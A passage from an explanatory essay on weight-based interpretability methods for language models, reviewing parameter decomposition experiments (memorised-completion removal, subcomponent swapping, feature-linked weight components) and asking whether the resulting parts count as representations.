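In a batch with two inputs of each kind, the unsplit memory has an importance of 1 on all four inputs, and its penalty is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. With the split into (½, ½) and (1½, −1½), each part has an importance of 1 on only two inputs, and the two penalties add up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, so the method favors the split.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they had trained on general text. They left out the tables that turn tokens into activations and back. The other 24 tables had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these per token, or about 2%.

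The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicted text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same error as the decomposed model.

| Subcomponents | Error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant ones randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

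So a small fraction of the subcomponents does most of the computation on each token, but the loss of accuracy is considerable. The worst-case results, from a search for damaging masks, are less encouraging. KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved from the original model's, was 0.83 when the search took 20 steps, 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so the predictions after the 160-step search were much worse than a uniform guess.

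Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. That is reasonable, because thousands of subcomponents with negligible individual effects can have a large combined effect if a search finds a combination in which those effects add up. But then the requirement that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in *any* combination is only an ideal, and there is no agreed standard for how closely a decomposition should meet it.

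### Words, brackets and emoticons

Many of the subcomponents have recognisable functions. Some are in the attention layers, where the amount of information copied from an earlier token depends on the dot product of a *query* from the current token and a *key* from the earlier one. In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens. Both subcomponents are spread over several attention heads, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

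Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its partner key subcomponent responds to the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". The query subcomponent responds just as strongly to the verb in "he was", but it usually has no effect there because no key matches it. The pair sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

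To see how subcomponents work together, the researchers studied the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" with the others off, and found six. Four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. With only these six on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

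This circuit is misleading, because the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when the researchers turned the other subcomponents partly back on in a damaging combination. The six subcomponents are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the routes to other words. A circuit that had to withstand such combinations needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, which usually tested a circuit with everything else switched off.

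Removing one part from the full model gives better evidence of what that part does. Removing a subcomponent at the end of the "princess" route changed the model's top prediction to "his". In another example, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing two subcomponents lowered this to 0.046. The model still predicted closing marks, but of other kinds, such as a round bracket, so these subcomponents have quite a specific effect.

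Interpreting individual subcomponents is less reliable. One subcomponent on the "princess" route responds to female names and texts about women, but also to unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones. In a more general test, researchers gave a language model several texts that activated a given subcomponent and one that didn't, and asked it to identify the one that didn't. The subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder features once the researchers ignored very low importances.

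Finally, the researchers edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and replaced its output pattern U with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, but still handled colons in ordinary text as usual.

For comparison, the researchers trained small corrections to the same table of weights. A correction trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit at the same level of success. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in the rest of the text. The comparison slightly understates the value of the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to choose the training examples. Still, knowing which part to change has not yet produced better edits than ordinary training with plenty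 of data.

### Removing a memorised completion

Fully decomposing a network's weights takes a lot of compute, much of it used on mechanisms that a researcher may not care about. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) split only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and put the rest into one large catch-all component. The subcomponents must reproduce the network's output on the chosen inputs even when the catch-all is partly or wholly missing, while the catch-all stays on for general text.

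The general text is essential, as the two-weight memory shows. If we care only about the input (1, 1), the component (1, 0) gives the right answer, 1, and the catch-all (1, −1) adds 0. But removing (1, 0) changes the answer for the other input from 3 to 2. The component (½, ½) also gives 1 for (1, 1), and removing it leaves the other answer at 3, so we need the second input to tell which component is better.

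Vigouroux and Sharkey first extracted everything that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these imitated the original fairly well on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it tended to output "the" regardless of the input.

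Their most informative experiment used a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its token tables. Python programmers often write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorised both lines. The method found 248 subcomponents for the two prompts. Some mattered for only one prompt and others for both.

Removing the subcomponents specific to these completions made the model unable to produce "np" or "pd" after the prompts. Its predictions for other text hardly changed, with divergences below 0.01. When the researchers repeated the decomposition without general text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents had large side effects.

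They also exchanged the output patterns U of two "numpy" subcomponents with those of two "pandas" subcomponents, adjusting their strength but leaving the patterns V unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. It still predicted "np" and "pd" correctly in unrelated contexts. This is good evidence of recombination, because half of one subcomponent worked with half of another, and the decomposition was not trained for such exchanges. The researchers chose the two pairs in advance and tried no others.

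These experiments come closer than ROME to testing how a model stores what it has learned, because the researchers removed and rearranged components of the model's own weights instead of adding a new one. But they chose an easy case, a completion that always follows the same three words. A fact is much broader, because a model may need it to answer many different questions. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to remove.

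### Tying weight components to features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached a much larger model by decomposing weights and activations together. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations, and each of its features also switches one weight component on or off. If *x* is the input to a table of weights and *y* its output, the components must reproduce *y*:

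ŷ = g₁(V₁ᵀx)U₁ + g₂(V₂ᵀx)U₂ + …

Each *g* is 1 when its feature is active and 0 otherwise. The training loss adds ‖y − ŷ‖² to the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The error therefore comes from the table, not from the end of the network many layers later.

They tested the method on one attention table in Qwen-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and compared it with their own runs of the adversarial method.

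| Result on Qwen-3-8B | Cao | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| picking out the odd text (chance is 0.20) | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| overlap between components' active tokens | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| precision of removing components, compared with random removal | 6.7 times | 0.9 times |

The last row compares how much a chosen feature and other features changed when the researchers removed the components that most affected the chosen feature. Cao and colleagues' method did far better than random removal, but the chosen feature still changed only 0.053 times as much as the others.

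The adversarial method scored poorly here, although it did well on the four-layer model. Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to the distance between an inner table and the network's final output. This distance can't be the whole explanation, because adding their local error to the adversarial method raised its first score only from 0.22 to 0.24.

They also split 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, into 442,368 components. To complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to find the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that do this, and Cao and colleagues found weight components inside them for several of the known steps. Removing one pair of query and key components greatly weakened a head's attention to the repeated name.

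However, Cao and colleagues don't require the components to add up to the original weights. They dropped this requirement, and the one about removing unimportant components in any combination, after finding that the two had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about how the model's own weights divide. For example, adding (2, 2) to the small memory's weights changes only one of its answers, but that doesn't show that (2, 2) was a part of those weights.

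The methods that have reached larger models do less than a full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey leave most of the network undivided, while Cao and colleagues do not require the components to sum to the original weights, and they split only one table in their largest model. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, the four-layer model was still the largest to be fully decomposed, and decomposing a leading language model would take several orders of magnitude more computation. There would also be no known answer to check the result against.

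### Found or imposed?

All of these methods train for separation, so the separate parts they find may reflect the training more than the network. This happened with a toy network that applies a simple function to each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. The attribution-based method split the network's output table into 100 components, roughly one per input, and Braun and colleagues reported these as the network's mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* found instead that the table was one component of rank 50, which the network needed for every input, and attributed the earlier result to a poor choice of *k*.

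The newer method also split the output table into about one subcomponent per input when the researchers gave the importance penalty too much weight. They could recognise that this was a mistake because the importances fell well below 1 and the output errors rose. These signs are harder to interpret in a language model, where some error is always present and nobody knows the correct decomposition.

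Some good evidence suggests that the parts aren't just products of the method. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents as usual, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, so the parts didn't keep splitting as dictionary features do. An unnecessary subcomponent would do harm because it could be partly on when it shouldn't be, and the components would then no longer add up to the right output. The exchange of "np" and "pd" would also be hard to explain if the parts were arbitrary.

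Even when the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves can differ between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared runs of the full decomposition of the four-layer model from different random starting points, matching each subcomponent with the most similar one from the other run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average similarity was only 0.48 for the output patterns U and 0.51 for the input patterns V. Their own decomposition of the two Python prompts was much more consistent between runs, especially in the input patterns.

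Some disagreement is harmless. Suppose a table of weights passes two numbers on unchanged, so that its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is the sum of two rank-one tables in many ways, including these:

| | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| one split | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| another split | rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) | rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½) |

If a table is split into two pieces and most inputs need both, a loss based on removing pieces gives no reason to prefer one split over another. The real component is the whole table, and the individual pieces mean nothing on their own. Researchers can group pieces that always work together, but they have to know which ones those are. It is harmless for two runs to split the same table differently, but other differences between runs may be errors, and an average similarity doesn't show how much of the disagreement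 is harmless.

The parts also depend on the choice of inputs. The two Python prompts use 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition, but the targeted decomposition needed only 77 for them. On so few inputs, many mechanisms always act together, and the method can merge them into one. A coarse division may be right for a narrow purpose, but a count of a network's parts is incomplete without a description of the inputs they are meant to explain.

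Redundancy is a more serious problem because every method looks for the fewest components that reproduce the output. If a network does the same job in two places and either is enough, the method can mark one as unimportant. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two separate layers, and their decomposition missed many of the duplicate mechanisms. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, though not for the Python prompts. Someone trying to erase a fact from a model could remove every component the method found and still leave a working copy.

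A useful control would be to decompose networks that should have no meaningful parts, such as the untrained ones on which Lepori and colleagues tested their masks. Another good test would be the network that gradient descent trained to draw a skull. If its weights seemed entangled only because they were examined one at a time, decomposition should find components for features such as the eyes and mouth.

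### Mechanisms and representations

Even a perfect decomposition would answer only one of Ramsey's objections, that nothing in a network's weights corresponds to a single item or step. The subcomponents for "numpy" are spread over many weights, yet removing them erases one completion and leaves other text almost unchanged, which contradicts his claim. But this does not show that the subcomponents represent anything, since a part can have its own function without being a representation.

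Suppose a pocket calculator has a separate circuit for square roots, and the other buttons still work if we remove it. The circuit takes in a pattern that stands for 9 and puts out one that stands for 3. The patterns are the representations, and the circuit is a mechanism that acts on them. The circuit doesn't stand for square roots, even though it is separable and has an obvious function.

Most weight components seem to be like the circuit. The clearest example is the pair that directs attention to recent tokens. It is active on almost every token, whatever the text is about, and removing half of it has a large and predictable effect. Every mechanism would count as representing whatever it does if we said that this pair represents the rule "look at what came just before". Ramsey's job description challenge is meant to rule out this loose use of "represents".

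The researchers mostly describe their components in the same way. Braun and colleagues call them "mechanisms", and Cao and colleagues write that "Activations represent information, while weights read, transform, and write that information." On this view, the components are the steps of the algorithm, and task-decomposed representations are the activations that pass between them. Decomposing the weights then helps identify representations indirectly, by showing where one step ends and the next begins.

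A "numpy" subcomponent works like an entry in a look-up table, as do the stored coordinates in the modular addition network. Its input pattern V picks out the right context, and later layers use its output pattern U to predict "np". The exchange experiment supports this reading, since swapping the stored patterns swapped the answers.

U is therefore a plausible stored representation of the answer, and V is a template like the fan-ins of the colour network. The fact that numpy goes with "np" lies in the connection between U and V within one subcomponent. Neither U nor V represents that fact, and no later step takes the connection as an input. Ramsey can still call the connection a disposition, but it is now one that someone can find, remove and rewire without disturbing the rest of the network.

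To test whether components work like a map, one would need to apply Artiga's test, which scrambles the relations within or among components and checks that the network does worse. The losses don't select for such relations and may even hide them. If a group of weights worked as a map, the network might need the whole group for every question about the mapped area, and a method that searches for parts used on few inputs would return it as one large block. The rank-50 table looks like such a block in its decomposition, but it only passes values on, so counting the components in use can't distinguish a map from a simple relay.
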